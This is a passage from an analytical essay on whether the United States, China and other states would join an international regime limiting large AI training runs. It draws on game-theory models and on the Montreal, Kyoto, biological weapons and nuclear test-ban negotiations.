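The United States and China would probably lose the most from disclosure, because each would be opening sites to the rival best able to use what it learned. It is hard to say which would lose more. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state whose government runs the relevant sites than for an open one where civilian companies do, which suggests that China would. But in its 1951 report, the CIA expected the United States to learn more about general conditions in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union to gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, where its own intelligence was poor. If AI is similar, American inspectors would learn more about China as a country, and Chinese inspectors would learn more about how to build advanced models.

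Neither government has yet had to accept this risk. The dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 has no verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

Inspections in a small state such as Fiji would reveal almost nothing, since inspectors would find no large cluster and few military secrets. But if Fiji's ministries used an American AI service, their questions could be among the usage data that the United States had to open to verifiers.

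Middle powers that host other countries' computing are in a more awkward position. If an American company trained models in Japan, an inspection there could expose American secrets to China, and the American government might press Japan to keep the inspectors out. Japan would then risk either breaking its obligations or offending its main ally. If Japan's armed forces rented chips in the same building, Japan would also have its own secrets to protect. A host with no close military ties to the United States or China, and no sensitive work on the site, would have much less to lose.

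## Why a major power's loss can block a regime and a small state's rarely does

Any state that expects to lose from a regime, through cancelled training runs or exposed secrets, can refuse to join. An AI training regime would work much as before if Fiji refused, but the other members would probably give up if the United States did. The argument's fourth premise, that a training regime cannot work without the United States or China, is therefore fairly secure. The third premise, that a state does not join or stay in a regime that leaves it worse off, needs correcting, because states sometimes join arrangements that leave them worse off than they were before.

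### What makes a state pivotal

A pivotal state is one without which the regime cannot do what it is for. A state can have this position for three reasons:

- It holds much of the activity that the regime regulates. With 72% and 10% of the world's AI computing power, the United States and China could each go on training very large models outside.
- The treaty gives it a legal veto. Negotiators can write that a treaty takes effect only once certain states have ratified it, as they did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which names 44 of them.
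- It is too strong to coerce. If other states can force a country to comply, they do not need its consent.

A state may have a legal veto, a large share of AI computing, or the ability to resist pressure to comply without having the other two. If a treaty required every UN member to ratify it, Fiji would have a veto despite having no large clusters. Negotiators can avoid that by requiring fewer ratifications, but no change to the treaty's wording would alter how much computing is in the United States. Malaysia hosts a growing amount of computing but imports its chips, so the exporters could put pressure on it. Russia would be hard to coerce, but it has little AI computing, so a regime could probably work without it for some time. The United States and China are the only states that both hold a large share of the computing and could resist pressure to comply. They would very likely insist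 on a legal veto as well.

### Removing one state at a time

The invented example, in which the leader's net position was −35 and the follower's was +31, can show how much each state's membership matters. Suppose all four states have joined and one then leaves. Assume that the regime still cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if the small state leaves, by 0.95 points if the middle power leaves, and by 0.2 points if the leader or the follower leaves. Assume also that when the leader or the follower leaves, the remaining members lose all their assurance, because they most needed to watch the state that left. The table gives each remaining member's net position in billions of dollars a year.

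| Who leaves | Cut in risk (points) | Leader | Follower | Middle power | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | −35 | +31 | +12 | +0.5 |
| Small state | 1 | −35 | +31 | +12 | – |
| Middle power | 0.95 | −40 | +27 | – | +0.45 |
| Leader | 0.2 | – | −73 | −9 | −0.3 |
| Follower | 0.2 | −135 | – | −9 | −0.3 |

When the leader leaves, the follower gets 0.2% of 8,000, which is 16, but still has costs of 89. It would lose 73 by staying, so it leaves too. The other two would also lose by staying, so the regime collapses.

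This result depends little on the figure of 0.2. Without assurance, the follower would need a risk cut of 1.11 points to break even, which is more than the full regime achieves. The follower's costs might fall a little because the leader would no longer send inspectors, but even if its disclosure and direct costs disappeared, the follower would lose 44. The leader avoids a loss of 35 by staying out, and the other three miss a combined gain of 43.5.

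A small state's loss rarely blocks a regime. If its direct cost were 1 instead of 0.3, its net position would be −0.2 and it would leave, but the others would continue as before. The regime is at risk if many small states stay out at once, because developers could then move their computing there. A strict limit increases this risk because more countries have enough computing power to break it. At the pace used in the earlier example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. However, few of these countries could resist joint pressure from the United States and China.

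### Why a pivotal state cannot free-ride

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. The agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

A text from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through his model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem:

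each country's net benefit = 10 × total cuts by all countries − 0.125 × (its own cuts)²

Each country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own. Without an agreement, each of the ten countries cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800. If all ten chose their cuts to maximise their joint benefit, each would cut 400 units and get 20,000. But a country that left this agreement would get 32,600, because the other nine would still cut 360 units each.

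In Barrett's first model, members leave the agreement until only three remain. A fourth member would get 5,600 inside the agreement and 6,200 outside it, but none of the last three would gain by leaving. The three-country agreement achieves about 12% of the possible gain. The remaining members can punish a country for leaving only by cutting less themselves, and when there are many of them, each has reason to cut only slightly less. In a second model, where countries interact repeatedly, Barrett again finds that agreements do little when many countries share the resource.

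With only two countries, the same formula gives a very different result. Both stay, since each gets 800 by cooperating and 600 if either withdraws. Neither can free-ride, because an agreement between two countries ends when one leaves.

Frontier AI is much closer to the two-country case than to the ten-country case. If both the United States and China gained from a limit on training, neither would be tempted to withdraw openly and enjoy the other's restraint. Either might still be tempted to cheat in secret, which the formula leaves out. However, the countries in the formula are identical and all gain from cooperating, so the result does not carry over to an agreement in which one of the two loses.

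A few large states can share the work of running a regime if each knows that the regime would fail without its participation. Hegemonic stability theory, an older theory in international relations, holds instead that cooperation depends on a single dominant state, which either provides the benefits itself or forces others to contribute. Under that theory, a regime led by two rivals would have poor prospects. Snidal (1985) challenged it in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, using simple formal models to show that the decline of a dominant power can lead to an outcome that is better overall and better distributed.

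In the invented example, neither frontier state could sustain the limits alone, since the leader would be at −135 without the follower. Together they would gain if the regime cut the risk by more than about 1.02 points. The leader would still lose if the cut were below 1.35 points, so the follower would have to compensate it.

### Joining and still losing

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "worse off" is compared with. If the comparison is with refusing, the premise is close to a truism about governments that act in their own interest. It is often false if the comparison is with their position before the regime existed.

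Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, argues that a state can join an arrangement voluntarily and still be much worse off than before the arrangement existed. The state stays in because the members that benefit would carry on without it, an ability he calls go-it-alone power. His cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. After the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988, Mexico could join them or compete with Canadian firms that had better access to the American market, but it could not return to the terms that all three had before. Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, writes that some strong states can remove the status quo as an option.

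In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insights into why states join international institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why those institutions have multiplied and grown stronger. The logic of go-it-alone power does not depend on that wider explanation.

Suppose a state considers AI fairly safe. It values the regime's reduction in risk at 1, which it gets whether or not it joins, and it would lose 5 by joining, so it would rather stay out. But if the members refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and the state would lose 8 as a result, staying out would leave it at 1 − 8 = −7 and joining would leave it at 1 − 5 = −4. It therefore joins, even though it is worse off than before the regime existed, when it was at 0.

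The members can put a state in this position only if they would still gain without it. They would still gain without a small state but not without the leader, because the follower loses 73 when the leader is absent. The leader therefore has no reason to believe a threat to go ahead without it. This means a major power that expects to lose can prevent a regime, while a weaker state that expects to lose may join unwillingly.

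### Two states in charge

Scher and colleagues apply this difference openly in their draft agreement. They write that the strategic interests of the United States and China "must be accommodated", and they expect a coalition led by the two to attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones.

The draft gives control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General, who runs a technical body that tracks chips and checks their use. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may let other governments join its debates without a vote. It can also add members, and the candidates Scher and colleagues mention are states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

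Under this draft, only council members pay for the regular budget, so the United States and China would at first fund all of it. Small states would neither pay nor vote, whereas at the IAEA they pay a small amount and have a vote. With only two payers, the inspectorate would be even more exposed to late payment than the IAEA is.

Consensus protects each frontier state from changes that would hurt it, but it also favours whichever of them prefers no change. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. Their draft restricts AI research to stop that decline. If the restriction failed, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after two years, achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The Director-General can lower the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days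 unless both governments approve it. A government that wanted looser limits could therefore get them by vetoing a lower cap.

States that stay out would lose access to AI chips. Under the draft, only members may own or operate chips and chip-making equipment that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would apply export controls and could add sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could go further and disrupt the project. States that join would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

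Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A ban on selling chips to outsiders would be more credible than most trade penalties, because members that fear an outsider's training runs have their own reason to withhold the chips. Legitimacy is a harder problem, because the states at risk of punishment would have no vote on the rules.

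The same penalties would hurt the two countries in charge much less. If China left, the United States could tighten its export controls, but China would keep about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and its own chip industry. If the United States left, the remaining members would have to sanction the country with most of the world's AI computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement suits their interests.

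### Rivals that enforced a treaty together

Under the draft, Washington and Beijing would have to pressure other governments together while distrusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman combine two common accounts of the NPT, as a grand bargain that most states wanted and as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed.

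In this model, most states willingly give up nuclear weapons because they prefer that to a world where many countries have them. The superpowers coerce the few that would still build them. The arrangement needs both groups, because the willing states have to believe that someone will stop their neighbours from arming, and the superpowers can coerce only a small number of countries.

The superpowers had to cooperate partly to share the burden and partly to keep one from exploiting the other. If Washington had restrained West Germany while Moscow armed its own allies, the United States would have spent effort weakening its own side. Coe and Vaynman trace the cooperation to the trouble France and China caused within their alliances after acquiring the bomb. They support the model with the history of the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.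 They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier researchers had doubted.

The reviews that Maddux (2017) introduced in *Article Review Forum 68* find the theory elegant but raise doubts. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian, thinks trouble with allies mattered less than the Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and each superpower's new ability to destroy the other. If he is right, the United States and China may not work together on AI until each feels similarly vulnerable. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, points out that the model requires two superpowers willing to bear the burden of enforcement, and asks whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

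Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that American efforts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons are becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the great powers is eroding the cooperation the nuclear regime was built on.

An AI regime would have one advantage, because very few countries besides the two leaders could now train a frontier model. The leaders would therefore have few governments to coerce, provided they acted before the hardware spread much further.

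### India outside the nuclear treaty

The NPT also shows that a regime can survive a large state's refusal. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why its sponsors might leave some states out. Terms generous enough to satisfy the most reluctant country would give all the others more than they need to join, while a separate deal with every country would take too much negotiating. The sponsors therefore do best to use a standard treaty for states that give up little, add promises or threats for those that give up more, and exclude and punish those for which compliance is most burdensome.

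In Verdier's model, a state joins if:

payment for joining + penalty for refusing ≥ advantage of having the weapons − cost of building them

Mexico and Senegal had peaceful relations with their neighbours, so the standard terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were enough for them. Several American allies also needed a promise of protection. India had rivals in China and Pakistan, so it had much more to gain from having nuclear weapons. It refused to sign and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

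The superpowers responded by making it less attractive to stay out of the treaty. Under the treaty, a country that stayed out could still buy nuclear material if it accepted inspections of the plants that used it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which together controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, began to demand inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities. Non-members then faced the same inspections as members and gained nothing by staying out. Exporters of nuclear technology also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 to coordinate their controls.

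The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than negotiators feared in the 1960s. But India's refusal to join weakened the treaty. Pakistan also stayed out, and both countries now have nuclear arsenals. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, which gave India much of the trade that other countries had obtained by agreeing not to build nuclear weapons.

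The NPT could survive India's refusal to join because India's weapons mainly threatened its neighbours. Mexico and Sweden were still safer in a world where few countries had the bomb. An AI regime might have much less room for exceptions. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built by any non-member about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, any country able to build one could defeat the regime by staying out, unless others can stop it. If the main danger is instead that more governments and groups will acquire harmful AI tools, one refusal would make the regime less effective but not pointless.

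### Countries that supply the chips

A few middle powers have more influence than their share of computing suggests. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are home to the key suppliers named earlier, and Japan makes many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use. If these countries refused to let inspectors into their plants, a regime would have no reliable count of new chips. This makes them close to pivotal for verification, even if they train no frontier models.

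They could also try to change a frontier state's choices. Suppose the United States refused to join and the suppliers stopped selling to American buyers. The United States would keep its 12.3 million H100-equivalents. If capacity elsewhere grew 2.5-fold in a year, the rest of the world would have about 12 million, nearly as much. The United States would then give up much of its lead by refusing.

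This case is extreme and probably unrealistic. American companies design most of the chips and supply important parts for the Dutch machines, so a cut-off would damage the suppliers' own industries. Three of these countries also depend heavily on American military support, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. Verdier describes how the United States stopped the sale by threatening to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, while promising to keep its forces in South Korea. A similar dispute with Taiwan followed in 1975–76.

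The suppliers have less to threaten China with, because export controls have already cut off much of its access to the best chips. They are more likely to use their position to get better terms, such as a seat on the council, than to force either frontier state to join.

Taiwan is a special case because Beijing would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the practice for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar commitment on AI and open its chip plants to inspection. China would have to tolerate this arrangement, but it would have a strong interest in knowing how many chips TSMC sends to the United States.

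### Middle powers acting together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some control over their technology if they act together. The 18% of AI computing outside the two frontier states amounts to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 300 clusters of 10,000. But American companies own some of it, and the host governments could not easily use that part for their own training.

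A group can be pivotal even if no single member is. Suppose the example included four middle powers, and each one that stayed out made the risk reduction 0.1 points smaller. If one refused to join, the follower would still gain, but if all four refused, the reduction would fall to 0.6 points and the follower would lose 1. Together, the four could therefore demand a vote or a share of the permitted computing in return for joining.

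But they would have to stay united, and each would have a reason to make its own deal with Washington or Beijing. If one of the four accepted an offer of better access to chips, the risk cut would rise to 0.7 points and the follower would gain 7, so it would no longer need the other three. A joint call, such as the one 20 countries made in 2026, requires much less commitment than turning down such an offer.

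## Treaties from which a major power expected to lose

If the argument is right, a treaty will fail when a state it needs expects to lose from it. Four negotiations since the 1980s offer a rough test. The United States expected to gain enormously from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and pushed other countries to join. Later, its president, its Senate or both expected the country to lose from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, from inspections for biological weapons and from a ban on nuclear tests. The United States accepted none of those three, but their outcomes were very different.

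### What the United States expected from Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer and so let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States led the first agreement and refused the second largely because it expected to gain from one and lose from the other. He compares these estimates of the effect on the United States, in billions of dollars:

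| | Montreal with all parties | Montreal cuts by the US alone | Kyoto with all parties | Kyoto cuts by the US alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | +3,554 | +1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from a book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

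The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein concedes that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look good, but the United States would have gained even if the true benefits had been a hundredth of the estimate. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which settled a dispute between the EPA and the budget office. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously.

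On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but the gain would have shrunk as other countries' emissions grew. The forecast ozone loss for 2050 was 15.7% with no controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted, and 1.9% under the protocol. By 2100, American action alone would have reduced the loss only from 50% to 49%, while the protocol would have held it to 1.2%.

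Some European governments expected to lose from the Montreal Protocol. Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. The European Community wanted only a freeze, the United States proposed a 95% cut, and in 1987 they settled on 50%. Within a few years the scientific evidence had become stronger, Imperial Chemical Industries had seen that it could make money from substitutes, and the Community was pressing for a complete phase-out. American views had also shifted before the agreement. In 1982, members of the US delegation said that, given what they then knew, they would not have banned CFC sprays in the 1970s. A state's view of its own interest can therefore change a lot in five years, and a government that expects to lose from a treaty when talks begin may no longer expect to when they end.

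Kyoto looked much worse for the United States. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated its cost at $325 billion if developed countries could trade emission permits with one another. The cost fell to $91 billion with worldwide trading and rose to $852 billion with no trading. The benefits were small because the protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It exempted developing countries and required the others to cut their emissions only to slightly below 1990 levels. Even the lowest cost was more than seven times the expected American benefit of $12 billion.

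The same estimates show a net loss for the world, with benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion. Kyoto is therefore an imperfect test of the argument, because in the invented example the other states gain enough to compensate the leader. If Nordhaus and Boyer were right, Kyoto produced no overall gain from which to compensate the United States. Other economists, including William Cline, whom Sunstein cites, thought the protocol was better than nothing for the world, although its costs to industrialised countries exceeded their benefits.

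### The Senate's conditions

In July 1997, more than four months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), which opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution also opposed new limits on developed countries unless developing countries accepted scheduled limits of their own within the same period. *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records the result as 95 to 0, with five senators not voting.

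The resolution was not binding, and the senators had no final text to judge. They objected to the cost, but their first condition concerned which other countries would be bound, and the resolution listed China and India among those that would escape new commitments. Even a less costly limit would have been unwelcome to the Senate if it did not bind a competitor.

Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (White House, 2001), he objected that the protocol exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as evidence of a consensus that the protocol was "unfair and ineffective", although the Senate had voted before the protocol existed.

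### How Kyoto came into force without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, provided they included developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, put Russia's share at 17.4%. Without either country, the rest could reach only about 47%, so the American refusal to ratify gave Russia a veto.

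Most economists expected Russia to gain. Its target was to keep emissions at or below their 1990 level, and they had since fallen by about 30% because Soviet-era industries had collapsed. Russia could sell the unused allowance, and estimates from 2001 put the income at $4 billion to $35 billion a year. But *Russia and Japan* (2006) notes that Russia lost its most important potential customer when the United States withdrew.

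President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, expected Russia to lose. He predicted that its economy would double in a decade and push emissions above the limit, forcing Russia to buy permits or hold its growth to 1.25% a year. Economists at the campaign group Environmental Defense replied that he had ignored improvements in energy efficiency. They estimated that Russia would use 86% of its allowance even if its economy doubled.

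Henry and Sundstrom argue that Putin delayed ratifying the Kyoto Protocol partly to find out which side was right and partly to win concessions on other matters. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Bellona, an environmental organisation, describes this as a direct exchange for ratification. BuildingGreen's *Russia Tentatively Commits to Kyoto* (2004) quotes Putin as saying, a little less explicitly, that the Union's help in the trade talks "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol". Russia ratified in November, and the protocol became binding on 128 parties on 16 February 2005, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

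Russia's ratification brought the Kyoto Protocol into force, but the protocol did not require Russia to cut its emissions. Much of the progress elsewhere also had little to do with the protocol. Developed countries' combined emissions fell by 5.9% between 1990 and 2003, slightly more than the overall target of about 5%. The main cause was economic collapse in central and eastern Europe, where emissions fell by 37%. Canada, which had ratified the protocol, increased its emissions by 24% over the same period, compared with 13% for the United States, which had refused to ratify.

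In 2003, ten of the 15 countries then in the European Union were well short of their national Kyoto targets, and Sunstein thought most would miss them. This proved too pessimistic, as the 15 together met their joint target of an 8% cut for 2008–12, helped by the recession that began in 2008 and by credits bought abroad. But world emissions kept rising, because neither the United States nor China had a binding limit. Without the United States, Kyoto produced working rules for reporting and trading emissions, and some cuts in Europe, but it did not come close to controlling world emissions. Sunstein adds that other countries might have cut more if the United States, then the largest emitter, had joined them.

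### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed them until defectors revealed the programme. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, admit visitors to them, and accept investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

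The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that visits would put companies' trade secrets at risk. Visits might also expose the country's biodefence programme, for example by showing which germs its vaccines could not stop. He expected little extra security in return, because a weapons programme can fit into a small laboratory and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, and its staff can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. The administration did not try to quantify any of these harms or benefits.

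Critics replied that the draft already let the host restrict what visitors saw, and that American chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also argued that even weak inspections would make cheating riskier, and that American negotiators had helped weaken the draft that Washington now found too weak. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercial parts. Some critics concluded that Washington had mainly wanted to hide such work.

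Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the same inspections can be both too intrusive and too weak. Visits thorough enough to catch violations might have exposed too many secrets, and restricting them to protect those secrets might have left too many violations undetected. The critics' best answer is that the protocol did not have to catch every violator to be worth having. Whether it was worth the risk to American secrets depended on judgements that neither side could test.

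The other members could have adopted the protocol among themselves, as the Kyoto countries did, but they did not. They had been negotiating by consensus, and inspections would have been worth less to them without the country that had the most to inspect. Iran, China and several other states had their own objections, including to how the draft handled export controls, so American support might not have been enough. The ban on biological weapons remains in force, but it still has no inspections.

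### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. By July 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing its verification system. Nine of the 44 had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

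The Clinton administration expected the United States to gain from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, more than any other country, and could maintain its existing warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. A ban would make it harder for others to catch up. Opponents in the Senate feared that ageing warheads would become unreliable without tests and that other countries would cheat with explosions too small to detect. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48; approval needed 67 votes in favour. The vote came after only a few days of debate and followed party lines almost exactly, and many senators from both parties had asked to postpone it.

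The monitoring system went ahead anyway, and more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. Within hours of a suspected explosion, every signatory receives an estimate of its location, time, depth and size. The signatories, including the United States, fund the CTBTO's annual budget of about €120 million, which is less than the IAEA spends on safeguards.

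Countries have tested nuclear weapons on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. North Korea is the only country the CTBTO lists as having tested in this century, and the monitoring system detected every test North Korea declared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the CTBTO is confident it can identify any militarily relevant test anywhere. However, the CTBTO is judging its own system, and the senators were worried about very small tests. Inspectors could help settle a doubtful case, but no state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

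The treaty is only part of the reason for this restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed, and both already had large arsenals of tested designs. Russia also withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), which raised the number of required ratifications still missing from eight to nine. Even if the United States ratified, any of the other eight states could still keep the treaty from entering into force.

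### Three outcomes

One of the three refusals resulted in no regime, another in a regime without the major power that refused, and the third in a working practice without a binding treaty. The table includes Montreal for comparison.

| Treaty | What the United States expected | Who expected it | What the United States did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A very large gain | The EPA and the Council of Economic Advisers | Led the talks and ratified | A regime with nearly all states |
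| Biological weapons protocol | Exposed secrets and little extra security | The Bush administration | Rejected the draft | No inspection regime |
| Kyoto Protocol | A net loss, $313 billion on one estimate | Nordhaus and Boyer; the Senate and President Bush also feared economic harm | Signed but never ratified | A regime without the power |
| Nuclear test ban | A gain or a loss | The Clinton administration expected a gain; most senators feared a loss | Signed, but the Senate refused consent | A working practice without a binding treaty |

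In all three cases, some Americans with the power to refuse expected a loss, so that expectation cannot explain why the outcomes differ. The rules for when each treaty takes effect explain part of the difference. If Kyoto had required ratifying countries to account for 70% of the 1990 emissions instead of 55%, the United States could have kept it out of force permanently. If the test ban had required 100 ratifications from any countries, it would be in force today, with inspections available among its members. But most countries with nuclear weapons, whose tests matter most, would still be outside it.

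The outcomes also depended on what other states could gain without the United States. Europe could cut its emissions and trade permits without American help. Governments that wanted to know about nuclear explosions could pay for sensors and share the results. Inspecting each other's biotechnology industries while the largest stayed closed was much less attractive. In every case, a major power avoided being bound because it expected to lose, but this prevented the whole regime at most once, and even then other states also had objections.

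### How much these cases can prove

Sunstein warns that he has "only two data points", and adding two more does not help much. These cases are well known because diplomats produced a text. Where a major power made its opposition clear early enough, there may have been no text to study, so the cases could understate how often an expected loss prevents a regime. They could instead overstate it, because major powers may have quietly accepted many small treaties at a slight loss.

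It is hard to know whether estimates of loss caused the decisions. The book by Nordhaus and Boyer appeared in 2000, three years after the Senate's resolution. Earlier estimates varied so widely that politicians could choose one to suit them. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill by 2010. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, but that figure included more than energy bills.

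Russia's leaders changed their estimate of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost when their policy changed. DW's *Russia Ratifies Kyoto Protocol* reports that they called the treaty too costly in 2003, but that a year later officials were praising the financial opportunities it offered. In between, Russia had reached its agreement with the European Union. The EU's offer may have made ratification worthwhile, but it did not turn the protocol itself from a cost into a source of income.

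Sunstein answers that perceptions matter, and that senators did not need exact figures to see that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little. That seems right about Kyoto. But researchers who infer a perceived loss from a government's refusal cannot then use that refusal as evidence that losses cause governments to refuse. They need separate evidence of what officials expected beforehand. The records of the Montreal decision come close to providing it, because they show that economic analysis changed the outcome of an argument within the administration. The evidence about the biological weapons protocol is weaker, since it consists mostly of reasons the government gave when it announced its decision.

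In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and objects that Sunstein's comparison plays down differences between ozone loss and climate change. Ozone loss caused a vivid harm that people could link to sunbathing, and consumers could easily give up spray cans. Burning less fossil fuel required changes throughout the economy. Public fear and industry opposition might therefore have led to the same decisions even if nobody had compared national costs and benefits. However, those costs and benefits also include the fear of cancer and the cost of changing fuels, so these explanations are hard to separate.

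The test ban is the clearest case of domestic politics defeating a treaty that a government thought would benefit its country. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty that the president, the armed forces and 66 other senators support. Conversely, a leader may sign an unfavorable agreement for prestige or a concession elsewhere. So even a good estimate of what the United States would gain or lose on balance under an AI training regime would not be enough to predict whether the Senate would approve it.

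### Which features AI training shares with each case

A handful of companies make the best AI chips, just as a handful were able to end most CFC production. But companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. A limit on the largest training runs would still allow smaller and more specialised models. If these could do most of what armed forces and companies wanted, a frontier state would lose much less from the limit. But if some abilities come only from scale, the Montreal Protocol is a weak precedent for such a limit.

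Montreal was also unusual because the United States would have gained by acting alone. Other countries' CFCs would have taken decades to cancel out American cuts. A country could also gain by acting alone on AI if racing is dangerous enough, but in Gan's simulations a leader can pause alone for only 12 months before its rival overtakes it.

Kyoto is the closest match for the economic cost and the concern about rivals. AI, like energy, has uses throughout the economy, and the Senate would almost certainly ask what China had agreed to do. Unlike Kyoto, a treaty that bound both countries would meet that objection. Kyoto survived an American refusal, but an AI regime would have trouble doing so. Emission cuts add up, so each tonne that Europe avoided did some good whatever the United States emitted. If the danger is a single catastrophic AI system, one country's training run could undo everyone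 else's restraint. The United States also has 72% of AI computing, about twice its 36% share of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold.

The biological weapons protocol faced the same disclosure problem that AI inspectors would face. However, a cluster of 10,000 chips is far easier to find than a laboratory, so AI is easier to verify for now. This advantage would shrink if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on a few hundred chips. Inspections would then be less effective and more intrusive, because inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary sites.

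The test ban shows that states can build and share a monitoring system before they agree to be bound. A chip registry or a jointly trusted data centre could begin in the same way, and might survive even if the Senate refused to ratify a treaty. But sensors abroad can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas they can't detect what a data centre is computing. The frontier states would also give up more by voluntarily halting large training runs than the nuclear powers did by halting tests. Washington and Moscow stopped after decades of testing had given them weapons they trusted, while American and Chinese developers still expect their next models to be much more useful than their last.

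## Where the United States, China and other states stand in 2026

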